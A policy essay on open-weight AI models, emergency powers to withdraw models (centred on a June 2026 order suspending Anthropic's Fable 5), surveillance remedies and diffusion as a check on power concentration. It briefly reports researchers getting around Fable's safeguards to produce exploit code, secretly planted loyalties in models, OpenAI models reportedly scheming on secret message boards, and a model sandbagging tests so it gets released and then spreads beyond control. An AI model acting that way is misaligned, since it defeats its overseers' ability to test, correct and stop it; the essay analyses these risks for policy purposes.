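The measures lower in the table can reach copies of a model that the higher ones miss, but they intrude on more people. If the government removed a model from cloud services and a second attack then came from a private computer, officials would have a reason to adopt the more intrusive measures.

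How far officials need to go depends partly on the size of the model. Controls on hosting and chips would make a model as large as Kimi K3 much harder to use. But if a model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card could do serious damage, officials could control little except networks and people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

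His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No global institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
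- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom then considers the possible remedies. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails because others will rediscover the idea, and restricting materials fails if the materials are everywhere. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Changing people's motives helps little if one attacker is enough, because halving 1,000 willing attackers still leaves 500. For weapons that individuals can use, the remaining option is policing good enough to catch people while they prepare. This would require watching everyone, and because some countries might refuse, the world would also need strong global governance.

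He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A government might build it quickly after a few "warning shots". He expects that the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if several cities had already been destroyed.

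Published weights fit one part of Bostrom's argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" well, because nobody can recall them. But running a large model still takes scarce hardware, and software companies can fix the flaws it exploits. Bostrom is also concerned with devastation on the scale of at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Nothing anyone has done with an open model comes close. The danger is that a frightened government would adopt his remedy of intensive surveillance and policing after an attack far too small for his argument to justify it.

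Bostrom offers no overall judgement on whether such surveillance would be worth having. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government could fall into the wrong hands with no rival left to demonstrate a better alternative. He also writes that his hypothesis allows, in theory, for one dominant superpower to provide the global governance. This should alarm people worried about power concentration, because a system that can detect someone preparing a bomb can also detect officers discussing whether to obey an illegal order, and whoever took over the government would control that system.

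In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes two further measures that don't involve mass surveillance. One is to map possible technologies in advance so governments can steer research away from the dangerous ones. That could help with future models but not with weights already public. The other is to resist totalitarianism, because repression creates people who want to destroy the world. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father.

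A novel is weak evidence about real attackers, but whether surveillance reduces attacks overall depends on how many plotters it stops and how many more repression creates. If surveillance stopped 90% of plotters, repression would have to increase their number tenfold to cancel the benefit, whereas if it stopped only half, doubling their number would be enough.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government has already shown how quickly it can cut off access to an AI model. It acted out of concern about a weakness in a closed model's safeguards, not in response to an attack with an open-weight model.

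Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

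The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence for any foreigner to use either model. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models worldwide that night.

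Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the government's case, as David Sacks presented it, that the bypass could help someone build a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It later tested several, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight family, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the order did very little to limit what attackers could do.

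The legal basis was uncertain. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter applied to every foreigner, although the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Export law treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable's users see its answers, not its weights or code, and the department had said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as release. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, but he doubted that remote use was an export.

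The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and to share information about misuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

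Members of both parties criticised the department at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, said other departments had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the president's officially voluntary framework for early government access.

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model people anywhere could download. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so only the timing and marketing could have been a response. But if emergency orders against closed models move users to open ones, the government will have fewer users it can cut off in the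 next crisis.

The same kind of order would work badly against an open model because no company could switch off every copy, and export rules exempt software that is already widely available. For a Chinese open model, the government might instead rely on a national emergency that President Trump declared in 2019 over foreign threats to American communications technology. Harvard Law Review considers that declaration a poor basis for the Anthropic order because it concerns imports and foreign adversaries. Those objections would be much weaker if the government used the declaration against an American cloud company hosting a Chinese model. Officials may therefore already have the emergency powers they would use in a crisis.

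### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in which the US government gained powers during each world war and the Depression and gave up only some of them afterwards. A Senate committee found a similar pattern in 1973, when four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Together they gave the president access to about 470 special legal powers. Congress passed a law in 1976 to control such emergencies, but the emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

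The collection of Americans' phone records after September 2001 shows how this can happen even when a law has an expiry date. The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting the records in bulk that October on the president's authority alone. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. In 2006 a secret court, which heard only the government's side, approved the programme under Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry.

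Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it several times. Most voters couldn't object to the phone programme because they didn't know it existed until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order in June 2013. In January 2014, a federal oversight board reported finding no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015, an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress then banned bulk collection, which stopped that November, 14 years after it began. Section 215 lapsed in 2020.

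The expiry date eventually helped by forcing Congress to vote again in 2015, when the public knew about the programme. Earlier renewal votes did little good because the programme was still secret. An emergency AI programme that monitored private computers could be even harder to challenge, since the people affected might never find out.

Governments do lift some emergency measures. Most democracies ended their pandemic lockdowns, which everyone could see and many people disliked. The controls on Fable lasted less than three weeks, partly because they hurt a large American company and its customers. However, officials kept their influence over the company because Lutnick's letter reserved the right to impose the controls again. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

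Congress may make some of these powers permanent. Aspen Digital describes two bills from 23 July that would let officials restrict or shut down a model that threatens a catastrophe. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down. A developer that has published its weights can't shut down the copies other people run, so the law would in effect ban the open release of the most powerful models unless it exempted them.

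### What to prepare before a crisis

Better defences make a crisis less likely and give officials less reason to seek new powers. The main difficulty now is fixing flaws rather than finding them. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fix flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43, while attackers often start using a newly disclosed flaw within a day. It wants the government to give operators of essential services AI tools and people who can check the results. Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate an intrusion into its systems, so organisations should also have one ready on their own machines. If a government removed open models from every host after an attack, the people responding to the attack could lose that tool.

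Plans agreed in advance would limit what officials could improvise. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a safeguard bypass is. It would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. These companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so independent experts should help set it.

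A plan for open models would need different responses, because the developer can't repair every copy. It might look like this:

| What investigators have established | What officials could do | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help with a serious attack, but nobody has used it for one | Warn defenders and help them repair the flaws | No special power needed |
| Someone has carried out a serious attack, and an open model may have helped | Ask hosts to pause new downloads | After 14 days |
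| The model did help, and attackers couldn't easily use another instead | Order hosts to stop offering it, except to defenders | After 60 days, unless the legislature votes to continue |
| Attacks are continuing from private machines | Search particular machines with a court warrant | When each warrant expires |

The plan leaves out general monitoring of private computers, so a government that wanted such monitoring would have to ask for it openly. The government would also have to publish enough evidence for outsiders to check that an open model was involved.

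Expiry dates on emergency powers work best when the powers end unless legislators vote to keep them. In the US, however, the president can renew a national emergency every year and veto a vote by Congress to end it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 of the 100 senators are enough to keep an emergency going. In 2019, Congress voted to end an emergency over the Mexican border, but President Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. If emergencies ended by default, the president would need a majority in both houses to continue one.

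An order can take effect in 90 minutes, which is faster than a court can act. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later. A government can use short-lived orders like this to pressure a company before a judge rules. The export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from much of the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies. A better law would require a hearing within days and let an independent technical expert see the evidence, even if the public couldn't.

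Testing before release gives defenders some warning. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned a staged release of GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Two weeks is less than half the median repair time above, and the safeguards still proved weak. Testing also doesn't protect a developer from an emergency order. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and the government still acted three days after release. A law could require officials to explain, before they withdraw a model, what they have learned since the tests.

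### Would moderate limits now prevent harsher ones later?

Özcan and colleagues think governments should act early. They want tiered release, stronger safeguards, and better protection for likely targets. If one misuse could end openness, a developer that accepts a delay today may be protecting its freedom to publish later. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

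This argument is strongest for limits that make an attack less likely. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would make a biological attack harder whichever model the attacker used. Limits on release are less certain to help, because the attacker can use a model from a country without such limits. After such an attack, the public might demand harsher rules anyway.

Early limits can also make harsher ones easier to impose. The June order used a legal tool that officials had already used to block chip sales to China. An office that already licensed open-weight releases could stop approving them the day after an attack, without the legislature's approval.

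Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious attack with an open model in the next five years, and a 50% chance that such an attack leads to lasting emergency control. The overall chance of lasting control is then 10%. If early limits cut the chance of an attack to 15%, the overall chance falls to 7.5%. But if the new licensing office raises the chance that an attack leads to lasting control from a half to two-thirds, the overall chance returns to 10%. The limits would then prevent some attacks without reducing the overall chance of lasting emergency control.

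These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. They still give some reason to start with measures that don't require new power to block a release, such as faster repairs, DNA screening and published test results. If a government also wants to license the most dangerous models, it should set the criteria, time limits and right of appeal before an attack, while opponents still have time to argue about them.

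## Spreading capable models as a safeguard in itself

Licensing boards, monitoring teams and emergency powers all rely on people who may themselves turn out to be seeking power. Supporters of diffusion want to publish capable models so widely that nobody gets far ahead. They think this avoids the problem because nobody has to decide in advance whom to trust.

If a company's executives used AI to manipulate a ministry, then the ministry, the opposition and the press could all run models nearly as capable. Outsiders could also check what powerful people say about AI. For example, independent researchers could probably have repeated part of Anthropic's test of whether other public models could do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5, because one of those models came from an open-weight family. A court or newspaper that has its own copy of a model also can't be cut off by a supplier.

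In its strongest form, the argument depends only on people with competing interests noticing and resisting one another's attempts to get ahead, as political parties, courts and companies do now. It doesn't depend on open models being harmless or on most users meaning well.

### From LeCun to Muse Spark Open

Yann LeCun made this case while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he warned of "proprietary AI systems that will soon mediate everyone's digital diet". If a few companies' assistants answer most people's questions, those companies can influence what people believe. LeCun thought this was a much greater near-term danger than any misuse of open models.

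Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an open letter in July 2024 that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep small groups of criminals in check. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released with the letter, matched the best closed models, so his condition roughly held at the time.

Meta then became more cautious. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, although Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised open models later in the series. In August it published the small Muse Glimmer. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its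 most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

The larger release, on 15 October, has 816 billion parameters and some limits on commercial use, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, so a small newspaper could keep a copy in its office. But Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days earlier, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). Meta had not published Muse Wonder's weights. So even a company that campaigns for open weights can have a more capable model than the people who rely on them do.

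Zuckerberg explained his reasoning in an August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but a society in which everyone had those skills would use them to repair its systems.

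The lawyer example works because a court has a judge and officials enforce the verdict whoever wins. Equally good lawyers would help little in a country where the police ignored the courts.

Meta's essay also mostly describes a service. The company would give everyone a personal AI agent, offer a free version and auction extra computing power. The auction would favour people who can pay more. Because Meta could still close an account, only the published weights make users independent of the company.

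Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more selective approach in 2023, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't need a central authority, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Publishing a powerful model fits this approach only if it helps defenders more than attackers. Buterin is a prominent supporter of decentralised technology, but he doesn't rely on diffusion alone. In January 2025 he also discussed a last resort for a dangerous period, a mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

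### What diffusion does about each risk factor

Spreading capable models helps most against exclusive access, because it gives everyone the abilities of the best published model. It doesn't reduce the lead a company gets from a stronger internal model or give anyone more chips. AiSeek reports Apple's claim that four Macs running Muse Spark Open produce just over 36 tokens a second. At that speed, generating a billion tokens would take more than ten months, while a company with a large data centre could generate them in an afternoon.

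Spreading capable models has mixed effects as a safeguard against secret loyalties. Researchers can study published weights for years without the developer's permission, and a ministry can ask models from several developers the same question and investigate if one answer favours a particular politician. But nobody can yet identify a loyalty directly from a model's weights, and the version that an army or company uses may differ from the published one.

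Spreading capable models can also spread a secret loyalty. If someone planted one in a model as widely adapted as Alibaba's Qwen, many of the models built from it might inherit the loyalty. Their users might not know where the models came from, just as Cursor's customers at first did not know the origin of its model. Comparing several models would be a poor way to detect the loyalty if they were all built from the same one.

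Spreading capable models does least against AI systems that are loyal to one person. Suppose a president has robots that obey no one else and orders them to close the parliament, while every citizen has a model as good as the government's. With these models, lawyers can show within minutes that the order is illegal, journalists can explain why in every language spoken in the country, and opposition parties can plan a general strike. The robots still close the parliament, and the strike won't stop them if AI also runs the power stations and ports.

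Citizens' models could have helped earlier. A legislator's assistant might have used one to read thousands of pages of contracts and find the clause that gave the president sole command of the robots. The legislature could then have refused to pay for the robots. Diffusion can also limit what the president does abroad, because countries with comparable models would be harder to dominate, but this would do little for people living under the president's rule.

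While coups still depend on human soldiers, capable models could help people contradict a false announcement that a coup has succeeded, but plotters could use the same models to fake more announcements. Whether soldiers believed the correction would depend on their trust in its source, such as a familiar broadcaster or their own commander.

### What happens if the frontier speeds up

The case against exclusive access depends on open models staying close to closed ones. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead a few months later, and a DeepSeek update soon came close to them again. If AI starts to do most AI research, open releases could follow closed ones just as quickly while the difference in ability grew much larger.

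The gap between a company's best model and the best open one is roughly the frontier's speed multiplied by the total delay:

gap = points gained per month × (lag in months + months held back before release)

The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which open models trailed by about 8 points in early 2026.

| Frontier's speed | Lag after release | Time held back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
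| 2 points a month | 4 months | None | 8 points |
| 2 points a month | 4 months | 3 months | 14 points |
| 6 points a month | 4 months | None | 24 points |
| 6 points a month | 4 months | 3 months | 42 points |

A gap of 42 points would be about six times the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Nobody knows what that would mean in practice, because an index of test results doesn't measure political or military power. But in the scenario in the last row, the public would be far behind the people inside the company, even with open developers catching up as quickly as they do today.

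Davidson and colleagues think progress could speed up by even more than threefold, with three years of progress happening in four months. At the current rate of 2 points a month, three years of progress is 72 points, so a four-month lag would become a 72-point gap.

The table also assumes that open developers speed up as much as closed ones. Open developers may not, since they have fewer chips and can't distil models that are still secret. If closed models accelerate to 6 points a month and open models stay at 2, the gap grows by 4 points a month, from 8 points to 56 after a year.

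The lag in months would show this only slowly. For the first four months, open models would be matching closed models from before the speed-up, so the measured lag would stay at four months while the gap in ability tripled to 24 points. After a year, the lag would be just over nine months. Anyone relying on diffusion should watch this gap as well as the lag, and ask companies how much better their internal models are.

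Open releases might slow progress at the frontier a little. CSET notes that free models can take revenue from closed developers and discourage investment in expensive research. CSET counts this as a risk to innovation, but slower progress would help keep the gap between closed and open models small. The effect was hard to see in 2026, when closed developers' revenue and computing power were growing quickly despite strong free competitors.

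### When an older model is enough

A large gap is most dangerous when someone can use a temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage. An executive with three months of unmatched hacking ability might plant a hidden loyalty in an army's robots. If open models caught up in the fourth month, auditors would have better tools, but the executive might already control the robots. Weapons design and automated AI research carry the same danger, because progress made during a lead can extend that lead.

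An older model is enough when the defender's task has a fixed standard. For example, a court clerk with an older model can still see that parliament never voted on a decree, however clever the arguments that the president's newer model produces for it.

Some software can reach a fixed standard too. Programmers can write a mathematical proof that a program never does certain things, such as reading memory it shouldn't, and a simple program can check the proof. The proof stays valid however capable the attacker's model is. Meta's essay predicts that widely available AI will make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, most organisations will have to keep finding and repairing flaws one at a time, and there a better model does help the attacker. A proof also covers only the properties someone specified, and it can't prevent an administrator from taking a bribe.

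Defenders therefore gain most from an older model if they use it before a crisis, to write clear rules about who may command what and to replace software that can't be made secure. Once an attack has begun, they are more likely to need a model as good as the attacker's.

### Pandemics and the cost of diffusion

The main objection to spreading capable models is that it also helps people who want to kill indiscriminately. Defence is especially slow in biology, because even a vaccine that AI designed in an afternoon would need testing, manufacture and delivery while the disease spread.

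In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the harm that open-weight models could do. He considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, an ability that Anthropic had just said Claude Opus 4 might have. He estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had it. In most years almost nobody would die, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions.

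His estimate is very uncertain. He puts the deaths from COVID at about 30 million and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase about three times as large, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID.

Meta's essay is more optimistic. It notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. A reader of Greenblatt's post similarly argued that terrorists could already use cheap methods to do far more damage than they do. Greenblatt agrees that there are few would-be attackers. But the probabilities he estimates are low enough that a few competent attempts could account for them, and one widely reported attack could inspire others.

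Despite the deaths, Greenblatt thought releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. He expected open weights to help outside researchers make AI safer and to make the public more aware of what AI can do, which would also reduce the risk of a coup. He estimated a roughly 30% chance that AI systems themselves would take over, and an expected death toll from AI of perhaps 20% of humanity.

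With expected deaths that high, even a tiny reduction in the larger risk would outweigh the deaths from open releases. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open releases would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced the larger risk by one part in 16,000. If expected deaths are instead 1% of humanity, the reduction would have to be one part in 800. Nobody can measure effects that small or be confident of their direction. Greenblatt himself notes that open weights could raise the larger risk by helping outsiders make AI more capable.

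The research benefit may not require the largest models either. One reply to the post said that safety researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and had mostly worked with much smaller models. If so, developers could publish small models without biological knowledge and keep much of the research benefit. But researchers may need larger models in future, and small ones would do little to balance the power of a company with a frontier model.

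Greenblatt didn't campaign for these releases, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He thought people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them either. In his view, a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

He thought open releases would probably become harmful once models could make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. This is a serious problem for spreading models as a safeguard against coups, because AI that speeds up research could also put one company far ahead. If open releases stopped at that point and closed models improved by 6 points a month, the gap would grow by that much every month instead of settling at 24 points.

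### Who counts as a defender?

Zuckerberg's essay for Meta also argues that the police and armed forces can keep terrorists and other criminals in check with their greater computing power and, in some cases, better models. This is plausible for many crimes. But a head of state trying to stay in office illegally would command the same police and armed forces, and so have the same advantage over everyone else.

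The argument therefore requires the state to be much stronger than a terrorist group but not strong enough to overpower the rest of society. Equal access to models can't produce that balance, which depends on courts, legislatures and divided command over the police and army. These have to constrain the state whether or not anyone publishes model weights.

Zuckerberg's essay proposes that leading companies give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that its engineers can start repairing critical systems early. That would help with security, but it would worsen the imbalance by giving the executive branch capable models before the legislature, the courts or the public had them. Giving auditors who answer to the legislature the same early access would reduce that risk.

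### Secret state models

The most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret. Releasing other models openly doesn't give anyone access to that one, and may help the government build it. A secret project can start level with the public by using the best published model, then get ahead by adding classified data and more computing power and publishing nothing.

Supporters of diffusion can reply that a government's secret lead would be less useful if the public also had capable models. A secret hacking model, for example, would give its owner less of an advantage if defenders already had good tools. They can also reply that outside experts who work with capable open models would be better at recognising when a government was doing something those models couldn't. Both replies are reasonable if the secret lead is small, but they don't help much if a government has automated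 its research and is several years ahead.

Governments might also avoid open models for sensitive work. CSET suggests that armies and intelligence agencies may find them too unreliable and work with closed developers instead, for more control over training. A secret project would still need chips, electricity and staff, which legislators and foreign governments might notice.

### A bet that can't be reversed

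A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, this is a reason to wait, since the developer can still publish the weights later.

Supporters of diffusion are right that waiting to release a model also has irreversible risks. If a small group used exclusive access to take over a government and then replaced the government's soldiers with loyal machines, citizens might never get another chance to remove the group. Whether waiting is safer depends on the model. It is clearly safer for a model that could help cause a pandemic but would add little to a plotter's ability to seize power. The choice is much harder for a model that gives its owner a large strategic advantage.

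Publishing a model changes little if it is no more capable than those already public. In 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without comparable safety evaluations. But the first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability decides for everyone that the risk is acceptable, and there is currently no standard for how sure it must be.

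Distributing a model widely wouldn't balance power between people if the model acted against its operators, because none of them would really control it. Platformer criticises Zuckerberg for treating safety as a question of who has AI and neglecting whether anyone can control it. It mentions reports that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. A company can shut down a closed model that does this. A commenter on Greenblatt's post worried that a dangerous model might deliberately perform badly in tests so that its developer published it, and then spread to computers where nobody could stop it.

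### Sharing closed models among several institutions

A company could instead share its best closed model with several institutions that can check one another, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for capabilities too dangerous to publish.

| | Published weights | Closed model shared with several institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the model | Some months behind the best released one | As good as the best released one, if the company shares it promptly |
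| Who gets it | Anyone with the hardware | Those whom the company or government selects |
| Can someone withdraw it? | No | Yes |
| Can users inspect the weights? | Yes | Only if the company allows it |
| Help for terrorists | They get the model too | Little, unless a member misuses it or the weights leak |
| Effect on robots loyal to one leader | Very little | Very little once they are in service |

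When frontier models are improving quickly, sharing them with institutions works better than publishing them, provided the institutions get access early enough. In the scenario with a 42-point gap, institutions that received each model on the day of its release would still be 18 points behind the company's own staff, who would already have been using it for three months. To remove that 18-point gap, the company would have to give the institutions access at the same time as its own staff.

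Members of a sharing scheme also need to know that they are getting the real model. Konwinski describes a policy, which Anthropic reversed after criticism in 2026, under which a product could secretly give worse answers when a customer seemed to be training a competing model. A company that wanted to hide something could do the same to an auditor. With published weights, two users can compare files to confirm that they have the same model. Members of a sharing scheme would instead need inspectors inside the company, or secure hardware that could prove which model had answered.

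A larger group has more institutions able to raise the alarm, but also more people who could misuse the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 1% chance of misusing the model in a given year. The chance that at least one member does so is about 5% with 5 members and 39% with 50. But a misuse would do less harm if 49 other members had the same tools, so the larger group could still be safer, especially if members could read one another's logs.

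Better access for outside researchers would weaken one argument for publishing dangerous models. Greenblatt says the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers the access they need, including versions without trained refusals and a way to study a model's internal workings. A company could give a few hundred researchers this access without publishing the weights.

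Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" but wants access to extend beyond a company's chosen partners. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, its own large supply of computing power and access to the best models. Scientists could then find mistakes in frontier systems without joining a secretive company. He accepts that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, so it would be better at checking their models than at competing with them. It would also need a rule about what to publish, since an open commons could release a dangerous model as easily as a company could.

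Shared access to AI models is easy to cut off when a head of state is the threat. A president planning a coup could order a company to cut off the legislature and the courts, much as the June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's customers. Those institutions would need a backup open model, already downloaded, that they could run on their own machines, even if it was several months older than the one they lost.
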